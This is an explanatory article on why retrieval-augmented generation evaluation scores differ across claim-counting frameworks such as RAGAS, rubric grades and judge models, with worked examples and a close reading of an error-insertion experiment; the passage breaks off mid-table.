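# Comparing evaluation scores for retrieval-augmented generation across frameworks and judge models

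## What a RAG evaluation score measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search step has just found. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020 (Brown, Roman and Devereux, *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025). A language model alone has no information about events after its training and is unreliable on rare facts, but a document collection can supply both.

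People who run a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system want to know how often its answers are right. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators usually have a second language model score them. The score then depends on that model and its instructions as well as on the answers, so two teams can score identical answers without arithmetic errors and still report results twenty points apart.

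### Correct answers and supported answers

When a RAG system receives a question, its search component picks a handful of passages from a collection. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes a reply. For example, suppose the question is when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum, and the search component returns a travel page with the sentence "The museum opened in 1987". The model replies "1987".

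The museum opened on May 11, 1986. This example is slightly simplified from a real case. A New York Times article, which the Miami Herald ran in 2026 as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes how Google's AI-written search summaries gave the year as 1987 and linked to a Wikipedia page that contained both years.

Whether "1987" is a good answer depends on what an evaluator compares it with. Factual correctness measures how far an answer agrees with a reference answer, which someone has already accepted as correct. The reference here is 1986, so the reply fails. Faithfulness measures how far the retrieved passages support an answer, whether or not those passages are true. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used scoring library, computes faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that follow from the retrieved text. The reply "1987" contains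 one statement and the travel page supports it, so faithfulness is 1.0, the maximum, even though the page is wrong. If the model had ignored the travel page and answered "1986" from memory, the reply would have passed on factual correctness and scored 0 on faithfulness.

Both combinations occur in practice. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and a day later Google's summary listed him first and cited his victory. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) planted common misconceptions in the retrieved text as a deliberate worst case, and an ordinary RAG setup then answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. *IRB* (2026), a paper on generating factual benchmarks, reports the opposite case. When the search step missed the right documents, models that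 could already answer correctly without them tended to do so. The two findings are compatible, since a passage that asserts a falsehood probably influences the answer more than an irrelevant one.

A study of Google's summaries by Oumi, an AI startup, shows how much the two measures can differ. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports on 1,609 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with reference answers that OpenAI compiled. About 91% of the summaries gave the correct answer, but only 39% of all summaries were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. Some of that gap arises because Oumi checked correctness only for the question asked but checked support for every claim in the summary. A summary that gave 1986 and added an unsourced remark about the house would therefore count as correct but not fully supported. This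 difference in scope does not explain why the two results moved in opposite directions between two versions of Google's model. On 158 questions that Oumi compared across both versions, the share of correct summaries rose from 89% to 94%, while the share both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Systems can also rank differently depending on the metric. In the 2025 LiveRAG contest, which Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIGIR 2025*, the organisers scored correctness and faithfulness separately. In the second session, the team that ranked last of thirteen on correctness ranked second on faithfulness, less than 0.001 behind the leader.

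Factual correctness is agreement with the reference answer, and reference answers contain mistakes. Google objected to Oumi's figures for this reason. Some researchers also use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense than RAG libraries do. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines whether the model relied on the document it cites. If a model learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and then retrieves a document that agrees, its answer can be supported by the document without having been drawn from it. The "faithfulness" scores that RAG libraries report measure only support.

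### Judge models, rubrics and frameworks

A judge model is the language model that does the scoring. It receives the question, the answer and a rubric, which is the written criteria and scale it has to apply. It also receives the reference answer when scoring factual correctness, or the retrieved passages when scoring faithfulness. The same reply can get different verdicts under different rubrics. Suppose the museum system had replied that it could not determine the year. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) uses a rubric with only two verdicts, under which this reply counts as incorrect. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) uses one with a class for incomplete answers, which includes refusals.

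A rubric grade is a single grade that a judge model gives to a whole answer. The main alternative is a claim-based score, for which the evaluator splits the text into single claims, checks each one and counts the results. Each check is an entailment check, also called natural language inference (NLI), which tests whether one text follows from another. A framework, such as RAGAS, DeepEval or RAGChecker, is a software library that sets the metrics, prompts and arithmetic of an evaluation.

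RAGAS began with a 2023 paper by Es and colleagues, who wanted to score RAG systems without reference answers because builders of such systems rarely have them. The paper proposed three measures: faithfulness, the relevance of the answer to the question, and the relevance of the retrieved text. The RAGAS library later added factual correctness, which needs a reference answer.

RAGAS itself uses a judge model, so the common phrase comparing "RAGAS with an LLM judge" is misleading. Its *Overview of Metrics* tells users to supply a language model before they compute any of the LLM-based metrics, and its *Factual Correctness* metric uses that model to split both texts into claims before counting the overlap. The comparison is between two scoring procedures, counting claims and grading whole answers, and both use a language model.

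Es and colleagues made such a comparison in the original paper. They ran their claim-based procedure on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k and, as a baseline, asked ChatGPT to grade faithfulness from 0 to 10. Both methods were tested on pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. In 95% of pairs, the claim-based procedure picked the answer that human annotators found more faithful, compared with 72% for the direct grade. Ties between grades were broken at random, which may have lowered the accuracy of the coarser 0 to 10 scale.

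### What goes into a reported number

Written out, an average score over n answers looks like this:

score = (1/n) × Σ read( judge( prompt( question, answer, evidence ) ) )

The judge model checks each answer against evidence, which is either the reference answer or the retrieved passages. A claim-based framework calls the judge several times per answer. The reported score therefore depends on the answers, the metric definition, the prompt, the judge model, how the framework parses the judge's output, and how it averages the results.

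Google's system may write a new summary each time it receives the same query, so a fair comparison of judges needs stored answers. Metrics with the same name can also have different definitions. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025), a set of metrics for direct grading, defines "answer correctness" as 0.7 times an exact match with the reference plus 0.3 times the judge's grade. Under that formula, the reply "It opened in 1986" earns at most 0.3 against the reference "1986" because it isn't an exact match. A metric that only checks whether the year is right would give it full marks.

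The judge model interprets the rubric in the prompt, but not always consistently. The RAGAS documentation warns that an LLM-based metric may return different results for the same input. A program then has to turn the judge's text into a number. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two ways to do this: searching the text for labels with pattern matching, or making the judge fill in a fixed data format. Pattern matching is easy to get wrong, because a careless pattern that looks for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect".

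A score can change substantially depending on whether it is averaged over claims or whole summaries. In Oumi's study, the 1,609 summaries contained 4,876 claims, about three each. Of the claims, 67% were supported, but only 39% of the summaries were fully supported. Much of this gap arises because a single unsupported claim excludes a whole summary from the "fully supported" group but lowers the number of supported claims by only one.

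### Three senses in which a score can transfer

Another judge model or framework could agree with a published score of 0.80 in three ways. The level transfers if it also gives about 0.80. The ranking transfers if it puts the competing systems in the same order. The verdicts transfer if it passes and fails the same individual answers. Someone choosing between two products needs the ranking, someone who must guarantee 90% accuracy needs the level, and someone using a judge to filter out bad answers one at a time needs the verdicts.

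*VersionRAG* (2025), which presents a system for documents that exist in several versions, scored the answers with a judge model and then again with a separate entailment model. The ranking stayed broadly the same, with the same systems at the top and bottom, but the scores changed. Of 17,377 answers about software, the judge accepted 4,521 that the entailment model rejected, and the entailment model accepted 405 that the judge rejected. The difference of 4,116 answers puts the judge's average score about 24 percentage points higher. In total, the two models disagreed on 4,926 answers, or 28%.

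Two procedures can also give the same average score while disagreeing on individual answers. If those 4,926 disagreements had split evenly, the two averages would have been identical, even though 28% of the answers were judged differently. Comparing the scores doesn't show which procedure is right. In this case, a blind manual check of 306 answers estimated that the judge model was wrong on about 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected, so when the two disagreed, the stricter entailment model was usually wrong.

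### Measuring agreement

Studies of judges report agreement with a few standard statistics, and each is blind to something.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

It runs from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau looks only at order. It takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both judges put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. (Versions that allow for ties adjust the divisor.)

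Now let two judges score the same five answers, with 0.5 as the pass mark.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | fail | fail |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | pass | pass |

Judge B scores every answer exactly 0.2 lower than judge A. The Pearson formula subtracts each judge's own mean, which removes the constant gap, so r is 1. Tau is also 1 because both judges rank the answers in the same order. But judge A's average is 0.64 and judge B's is 0.44, and they differ on whether two of the five answers are acceptable. A perfect correlation is therefore no evidence that score levels carry over from one judge to another.

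Cohen's kappa deals with verdicts. Two judges who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers, and kappa takes that expected agreement out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each verdict. In the table, the judges agree on three of the five answers, so p_o is 0.60. Judge A passes 80% of the answers and judge B passes 40%, so p_e is 0.8 × 0.4 for passes plus 0.2 × 0.6 for fails, or 0.44. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

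Correcting for chance can greatly reduce agreement scores on real data. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) asked two people to compare 80 pairs of deliberately falsified answers, one written by a human expert and the other by a program. For each pair, they had to say which answer better fitted the intended degree of error. The two gave the same response for 41 pairs, or 51%. But one chose "both are good" 44 times and the other 56 times, and chance alone would have produced 45% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.113.

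The meaning of a correlation between judge and human scores also depends on what is being scored. In LiveRAG, the organisers had people re-grade the thirteen leading teams on 105 shared questions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between the judge model's correctness scores and the overall human scores. Each item in that correlation is a team's average over many answers, so the figure is evidence about the ranking of systems but not about single verdicts. It also somewhat overstates agreement on the ranking, because four teams scored well above the rest with both the judge and the humans, which raises the Pearson correlation. Within those four, the judge ranked the humans' first choice third. Across the published scores, 61 of the 78 possible pairs of teams are in the same order under judge and human scores and 17 are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.56.

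## One answer scored by claim counting and by rubric

RAGAS factual correctness counts claims and returns a number between 0 and 1, while rubrics and other direct methods grade the whole answer. The same answer can score anywhere from 0 to 0.80 across these methods, even if the judge model never misreads it.

### How RAGAS counts claims

After splitting the response and the reference answer into claims, the judge model runs entailment checks in both directions, comparing each claim in the response with the reference and each claim in the reference with the response. The library counts the results:

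- True positives (TP) are response claims that the reference supports.
- False positives (FP) are response claims that the reference does not support.
- False negatives (FN) are reference claims that the response does not contain.

From these counts, RAGAS computes precision, recall and F1:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the response contains claims that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the response omits claims that the reference contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is closer to the lower value.

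The documentation's example is the response "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris." The reference contains the same sentence and adds that the tower is 1000ft high. The response makes one claim and the reference supports it, so TP is 1 and FP is 0. The response omits the height, so FN is 1. Precision is 1/1, or 1.0, and recall is 1/2, or 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. One team could publish the precision of 1.0 and another the F1 of 0.67, and both could accurately call their number RAGAS factual correctness.

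Writing F1 directly in terms of the counts makes it easier to see how much each kind of fault costs:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An unsupported claim and a missing claim lower F1 by the same amount. A wrong value usually counts as two errors, because the wrong claim is a false positive and the right one is missing. Suppose the reference has two claims, that the Bob Marley Museum is in Kingston and that it opened in 1986. A response that gives only the city scores 2/3, or 0.67. A response that gives the city and the year 1987 scores 2/4, or 0.50.

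The term "false positive" is a little misleading because it covers every response claim that the reference doesn't support, even true ones. If the Eiffel Tower response had correctly added that the tower opened in 1889, its precision would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 because the reference doesn't mention the date. Long, informative answers therefore tend to have lower precision when the reference is short.

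The judge model uses two prompts, one for splitting the texts into claims and one for the entailment check, and users can replace either. RAGAS's *Modifying prompts in metrics* includes a stricter entailment prompt that accepts a claim only "if directly stated". The example compares a response that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and describes it as "built in 1889" with a reference that describes it as "completed in 1889". A lenient check would match both claims, giving an F1 of 1.0. A check that treated "built" and "completed" as different would find one match, one unsupported claim and one missing claim, giving an F1 of 0.50.

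### The settings and their defaults

Four settings affect the score. The defaults below come from the RAGAS API reference.

| Setting | Options | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | precision, recall, F1 | F1 | Which quantity the metric returns |
| Beta | a number | 1.0 | The weight of recall within F1 |
| Atomicity | low, high | low | How finely the judge model splits a sentence |
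| Coverage | low, high | low | How much of the detail the claims keep |

A beta above 1 favours recall and a beta below 1 favours precision. In the standard formula,

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

so β² is the price of a missing claim relative to an unsupported one. At a beta of 2, one missing claim costs as much as four unsupported claims.

Atomicity can change a score more abruptly. The documentation's example sentence describes Albert Einstein as a German theoretical physicist, credits him with the theory of relativity and adds that he contributed to quantum mechanics. High atomicity splits this sentence into three claims, while low atomicity keeps it as one. If the reference didn't mention quantum mechanics, two of the three claims would be supported at high atomicity, for a precision of 0.67. At low atomicity, a strict entailment check would reject the single claim because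 the reference only partly supports it, and precision would be 0.

Coverage determines which details are checked for entailment. A sample sentence about Marie Curie gives her nationality, her two professions and her research on radioactivity. High coverage splits it into four claims, while low coverage keeps only the claims that she was a physicist and that she researched radioactivity. If a response got her nationality wrong, the error would count as a false positive with high coverage, but low coverage would probably drop it before the judge model checked any claims.

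The two low defaults can therefore push a score in opposite directions. Low atomicity can lower it, because a small error makes the whole claim containing it count as wrong, while low coverage can raise it by leaving the error out. The library's developers recommend high settings for in-depth analysis and low ones when only the key information matters. Published descriptions of the metric don't always mention these settings. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, for example, lists the three formulas but not the settings.

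### Differences between library versions

The documentation for RAGAS 0.2, RAGAS 0.3 and the current version gives the same formulas and default mode. The current description of the metric does not give the defaults for atomicity and coverage, so anyone comparing scores across versions should set both explicitly.

The code around the formulas has changed more. The release notes for version 0.3.9 (RAGAS, 2025) list factual correctness among the metrics that moved to a new interface. RAGAS's *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* also describes a rebuilt prompt system. Scores can differ after such a change even if the formulas stay the same, because new wording in the splitting prompt can alter the number of claims.

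The documentation for RAGAS version 0.1 describes a different metric, answer correctness. By default, it is 0.75 times a factuality score plus 0.25 times a semantic similarity score, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. If the Eiffel Tower response had a factuality score of 0.67 and a similarity score of 0.80, its answer correctness would be 0.70. The similarity score is poor at detecting factual errors, since two sentences that differ only in a year would probably still get a high score. Version 0.4 still includes answer correctness alongside factual correctness, and the two names are easy to confuse.

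### Grading the whole answer

Counting claims in F1 mode takes about four calls to the judge model, two to split the texts and two to check the claims. A rubric grade takes one, in which the judge model picks the grade whose description fits best. RAGAS's *Rubric-Based Evaluation* supplies default descriptions for use with a reference answer, paraphrased here:

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Entirely incorrect, irrelevant or out of line with the reference |
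| 2 | Partial match, with major errors or omissions |
| 3 | Agrees with the reference overall but lacks detail or clarity |
| 4 | Mostly accurate and close to the reference, with minor issues |
| 5 | Fully accurate, in complete agreement, clear and detailed |

This rubric leaves the judge model to weigh errors against omissions. Grade 2 treats them alike, while grade 3 mentions missing detail but not errors, so an almost complete answer with one serious mistake does not clearly fit any grade. The grade descriptions also include clarity, which is not part of factual correctness.

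The library uses this rubric only if the user turns the reference on. By default, it uses another rubric that has the judge model grade accuracy without a reference answer. "Mostly accurate" describes grade 3 in the default rubric but grade 4 in the reference-based one, so a judge model that followed the wording closely could give the same answer a different grade under each.

Answer Accuracy, which RAGAS's *Nvidia Metrics* describes, is a more compact form of direct grading. The judge model rates the response twice, each time choosing 0, 2 or 4. A 0 means that the response is inaccurate or answers a different question, a 2 means partial alignment with the reference, and a 4 means exact alignment. The second prompt swaps the roles of the response and the reference, which should offset any tendency of the judge model to favour a text because of its position. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025),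 in *Judge's Verdict*, write out the calculation for ratings S₁ and S₂:

Answer Accuracy = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

The score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. If only one of the two ratings is usable, that rating becomes the score.

Swapping the texts can also change how the judge model scores omissions. In the Eiffel Tower example, the ordinary prompt compares a short response with a longer reference, and the judge model would probably return 2 because the response omits the height. After the swap, the longer text takes the place of the response. It contains everything in the shorter text, so a judge model that doesn't penalize extra detail could return 4. The average would then be 0.75, or 0.50 if the library failed to read the 4.

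Partial alignment is a very wide category. A response with one correct fact out of ten and a response with nine could both get 2 from each prompt and score 0.50. The boundary with 0 is also open to interpretation. Han and colleagues had people grade the same responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 and instructed them to reserve 0 for failures and factual conflicts. A person following those instructions could therefore give 0 to a response that contradicts the reference on one point, while a judge model that rated it as partially aligned would give it 0.50. Such cases were perhaps rare, since 27 of the 54 judge models tested agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, or better.

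The simplest direct method is a binary verdict. RAGAS's *Metrics* includes a general-purpose class whose default outputs are "pass" and "fail", and the user writes the prompt. The prompt must define what counts as a pass. A strict definition might require a response with no errors or omissions, while a lenient one might require only that it answer the main question. Binary scores are easy to interpret when averaged, since a mean of 0.80 means that 80% of the answers passed. A mean F1 of 0.80 could come from a system that is always slightly incomplete or from one that is perfect on four out of five answers and completely wrong on the fifth.

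### The same answer under each method

Suppose someone asks a city library's help system how to borrow a laptop, and it responds:

> Cardholders can borrow a laptop. The loan lasts seven days and needs no deposit. Collect the laptop at the front desk. Bring photo ID.

The reference answer is longer:

> Cardholders can borrow a laptop. The loan lasts seven days. The library takes a deposit of $50. Borrowers collect the laptop at the front desk. They must bring photo ID. Late returns cost $5 a day. Borrowers may not install software.

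A fine split turns the response into five claims, because its second sentence contains two. The reference supports four and contradicts the one about the deposit. The response lacks three of the seven reference claims: the $50 deposit, the late fee and the ban on installing software. With 4 true positives, 1 false positive and 3 false negatives, precision is 4/5 (0.80), recall is 4/7 (0.57) and F1 is 8/12 (0.67).

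A coarser split might treat the second sentence, "The loan lasts seven days and needs no deposit", as a single claim. A strict entailment check then rejects the whole claim because half of it is wrong, which leaves 3 true positives, 1 false positive and the same 3 false negatives. Precision falls to 0.75, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.60, although the answer is the same.

Recall fell even though the response still covers four of the seven reference claims, because the RAGAS formula counts true positives among the response's claims and false negatives among the reference's claims. Merging two claims in the response removes a true positive, which lowers both recall and precision. If recall counted only reference claims, it would have stayed at 4/7, and F1 would have been 0.65. If the whole response were kept as one claim, there would be no true positives and F1 would be 0.

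Under the 1 to 5 rubric, a grade of 3 is plausible, because the response agrees with the reference overall and lacks detail. (A judge model that considered the deposit a major error might give 2.) To compare this grade with the other scores, someone has to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, and there are two common ways to do so:

(grade − 1) / 4 = 0.50

grade / 5 = 0.60

Converting a grade to a score with grade/5 gives a higher result than (grade − 1)/4 for every grade below 5. The gap is (5 − grade)/20, so it disappears at grade 5 and reaches 0.20 at grade 1. In one example from RAGAS's *General Purpose Metrics*, a response that the Earth is flat receives a grade of 1. Dividing by 5 turns that into 0.20, so a system that got every question entirely wrong would appear to be 20% correct. If everyone uses the same conversion, the ranking of systems by average grade stays the same, because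 both formulas only stretch and shift the scale. But if two teams use different conversions, their scores aren't directly comparable, since a grade of 3 becomes 0.60 for one team and 0.50 for the other.

The library returns the raw grade, so the user has to choose the conversion. Its examples also include scales from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 10. According to Snowflake, judge models in TruLens, another evaluation library, grade from 0 to 3 by default. Both conversions give the same result on any scale that starts at 0, but a scale from 0 to 3 has no middle grade, so a half-right answer has to score 0.33 or 0.67.

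The laptop response partially aligns with the reference whichever of the two comes first, so both ratings are 2 and its Answer Accuracy score is 0.50. A strict binary judge model gives 0 because of the deposit, and would give 0 for the omissions alone. A lenient one that checked only whether the response explains where to get a laptop would give 1.

| Method | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, fine split | 4 supported, 1 unsupported | 0.80 |
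| F1, fine split | 4 supported, 1 unsupported, 3 missing | 0.67 |
| F1, coarser split | 3 supported, 1 unsupported, 3 missing | 0.60 |
| Rubric, (grade − 1) / 4 | grade 3 | 0.50 |
| Rubric, grade / 5 | grade 3 | 0.60 |
| Answer Accuracy | 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Strict binary verdict | incorrect | 0 |

The coarser F1 and one of the rubric scores are both 0.60 by coincidence. A grade of 2 would have given rubric scores of 0.25 and 0.40.

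### Why no formula converts one score into another

No formula can convert these scores into one another, because the methods weigh omissions and errors differently. The Eiffel Tower response and the laptop response both have an F1 of 0.67, but the first only leaves out a fact, while the second makes a false statement that would send people to the library without the $50 they need. A binary judge model that fails any answer containing a false statement would score the first 1 and the second 0, so a formula would have to convert 0.67 into both.

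A binary verdict can't be converted into F1 either, because responses with different F1 scores can receive the same verdict. A strict judge model gives 0 both to the laptop response, which has an F1 of 0.67, and to a response in which every claim is wrong, which has an F1 of 0.

Rankings can reverse for the same reason. Suppose a cautious system typically gives four supported claims and no unsupported ones, and omits four reference claims. A more verbose system gives four supported claims and two false ones, and omits one reference claim. The verbose system has the higher F1 (0.73 against 0.67), but the cautious system has the higher precision (1.0 against 0.67) and would also score higher under a binary rubric that fails any false statement. A line fitted to two methods' scores on a sample of answers would only hold for answers with a similar mix of omissions and errors.

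Gharsallah and colleagues found that RAGAS factual correctness tracked deliberately added errors better than direct judge models did, but this doesn't determine how much an omission should lower the score. A false statement about drug doses is probably much worse than a missing one, whereas a missing item in a list of documents that a visa applicant must bring can be as harmful as a false one.

Evaluators can convert between the claim-based scores if they have kept the counts. With 4, 1 and 3, they can compute precision, recall or an F-score with a different beta. For the laptop response, a beta of 2 gives 0.61 and a beta of 0.5 gives 0.74. They can't compute any of these from an F1 of 0.67 alone.

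## Answers with known errors: RAGAS against six judge models

Precision, F1 and rubric grades can disagree about the same answer, and finding out which follows the errors most closely requires answers with known errors. Gharsallah and colleagues at EURECOM made some by inserting false details into correct answers, then scored them with RAGAS, a cheaper variant of it and six judge models. RAGAS and its variant, which count claims, followed the number of errors more closely than any of the judges did, and the team concluded that they measure factual correctness more reliably. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it used different models for the two approaches and inserted errors of a kind that suits counting.

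Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues presented the experiment at a workshop in Marseille in mid-2025, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025). The English version of September 2026 expands the discussion of related work but leaves the experiments unchanged.

### Five versions of each answer

The team took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a Google collection of real search queries whose long answers typically come from Wikipedia. They chose answers of 250 to 700 characters, which is a short paragraph. A language model paraphrased each answer without changing its facts, and the paraphrase became version A0. Versions A1 to A4 contain more and more false details, which a program adds in five steps:

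1. A grammar parser marks details in A0, such as dates, quantities, objects and descriptive phrases. It skips the subjects of sentences.
2. The program drops any detail that shares a word with the question, apart from common words such as "the".
3. A language model ranks the remaining details by importance, and the program keeps the top 80%.
4. The program deals these details into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor ones.
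5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods, so A1 has one altered group and A4 has all four.

One question is who the United States won its independence from, and the correct answer is a paragraph about the Fourth of July. A1 changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A2 changes the year to 1781, A3 changes the federal holiday to an unofficial event, and A4 replaces British rule with Spanish rule. Each version keeps the earlier errors and adds another, so the answers can be ranked without judging which error is more serious.

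The number of altered details doesn't reliably show whether an answer still gets the question right. In the independence example, A1, A2 and A3 all still name Britain. When the question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate, even A4 correctly names the vice president. Its errors are in the constitutional clause, the vice president's formal role and a count of past votes. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge the problem but have no figures on how common it is. Some edits also make an answer contradict itself. For a question about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", A1 credits Henry Bishop in one sentence and Stephen Foster in the next.

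### Comparison with an expert's versions

To check the program's work, a human expert also wrote versions for 20 questions. Two raters saw the expert's version and the program's side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched the intended level of error. They could also accept or reject both. Nearly all the A0 pairs were ties, so the team analysed the other 80 pairs.

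The team reports ties in 82.5% of those pairs, but it defines a tie generously, counting all 66 pairs for which at least one rater accepted both versions and neither rejected both. Both raters accepted both versions in only 32 pairs, or 40%. However, there were only two pairs in which one rater preferred the program's version and the other preferred the expert's.

The differences were probably too small for the raters to judge consistently, which is mild evidence that the program's errors are about as suitable as an expert's. The check did not test whether the step from A1 to A2 is as large as the step from A3 to A4, although Pearson correlation treats the steps as equal.

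### How closely the scores followed the errors

For RAGAS factual correctness, GPT-4o-mini split the texts into claims and checked them. The cheaper variant uses an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download, to split the text and a small entailment classifier to check the claims. Gharsallah and colleagues call it TruthScore on their project page. The six direct judges were also open-weight models. Each received the question, the response and the reference answer, wrote feedback and then gave a whole-number grade from 1 to 5.

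Scores should fall as errors rise, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with entailment classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim splitting with entailment classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Rubric grade | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Rubric grade | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
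| Rubric grade | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Rubric grade | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Rubric grade | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Rubric grade | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The gap between the methods is larger than sampling error. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is −0.78 to −0.70 for the best judges and −0.85 to −0.79 for the weakest claim-based method.

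Five versions form ten pairs, so misordering one pair moves Kendall's tau from −1 to −0.8. If the published values are averages over questions, as seems likely, then −0.95 corresponds to about one misordered pair in every four questions, ignoring ties.

The average RAGAS score falls steadily from about 1 on A0 to about 0.2 on A4. The curve for Prometheus 2 is nearly flat, even though its developers trained it specifically to grade answers against rubrics. It often scores correct answers too low and wrong answers too high. Its correlation is not 0, so its scores do fall, but the range is too narrow to tell much about how wrong an answer is.

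Larger models did not reliably do better. Phi-4 has a fifth of Llama 3.3's parameters but matched it on Pearson correlation, and replacing Llama with the smaller Gemma as the claim splitter changed the Pearson correlation by only 0.01. The two splitters could still have produced different score levels, because correlation doesn't measure them. As *DecMetrics* (2025) points out, two models that split a text into different numbers of claims will give it different factuality scores.

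### Why these errors suit a claim counter

Suppose an answer contains n claims and the program replaces k of them with false ones. Each replacement adds an unsupported claim and leaves a reference claim missing, so TP is n − k, while FP and FN are both k. Then

F1 = 2(n − k) / (2(n − k) + k + k) = 1 − k/n

F1 therefore falls in a straight line as the number of false claims rises. With 80% of the claims replaced, it is 0.2, about where the RAGAS curve ends. Gharsallah and colleagues take this match as a sign that the metric is well calibrated. The match does show that GPT-4o-mini could split and check the claims fairly accurately. But the experiment defines the degree of error as the number of altered details, and F1 counts almost the same thing. A perfect claim counter would come close to −1 whether or not counting claims is a good way to measure factual correctness.

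(The match is not automatic, because a detail is smaller than a claim. If one claim contains both a day and a year, changing the day already makes it false, and changing the year at the next level costs nothing more.)

The program also mixes important and minor details in every group. A judge that lowers its score more for a wrong country than for a wrong clause number therefore gets no credit for the distinction, and may even do worse on this test because its scores will fall in uneven steps.

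The judges' rubric doesn't work by counting. Grade 3 is for answers that are mostly correct with some inaccuracies, grade 2 for answers with multiple inaccuracies, and grade 1 for answers that are mostly incorrect. Take an answer with ten separate details, two of which change at each level:

| Version | False details | F1 | Plausible grade | Harsher grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
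| A1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| A2 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither set of grades puts any pair in the wrong order. Even so, the plausible grades have a Pearson correlation of −0.94 with the error level, and the harsher grades have one of −0.87. With the usual adjustment for ties, Kendall's tau is −0.95 for the plausible grades and −0.89 for the harsher ones. A judge that applied the harsher reading to every question would match the Pearson correlation of RAGAS but have a weaker Kendall's tau.

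So the five-point scale explains only part of the judges' deficit, since all six did worse than even the harsher grades would have. They must also have graded inconsistently, either within questions or between them.

A finer scale would not necessarily make a better judge. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judge models agreed best with human graders on a scale from 0 to 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats a judge's whole-number grade as a rounded version of a finer judgement. If so, evaluators could keep the five grades and recover some of the lost detail by averaging them, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

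### The same model with and without claim splitting

GPT-4o-mini ran RAGAS but never graded answers directly, and none of the six judges ran RAGAS. RAGAS's advantage (−0.87 against −0.74) could therefore come from the method, the model or both. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears under both approaches, with −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 as a claim splitter. That comparison is closer, but a separate classifier checked the claims Llama split, so the two approaches still didn't use the same model throughout.

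The judges were also fairly small, at 4 to 70 billion parameters, and all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their results don't describe the judge models of late 2026.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran the missing control with newer models. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The inputs stayed the same while the instructions changed. In one version, the judge applied a rubric to the whole candidate answer. In the others, it split the candidate answer, the reference answer or both into claims.

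Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, which the judges nearly always accepted. The others depended on the dataset. In TruthfulQA they were false answers, typically common misconceptions. In ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several sub-answers, they contained only the first half of the sub-answers. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Method | False answers: Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Incomplete answers: Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
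|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, whole answer | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
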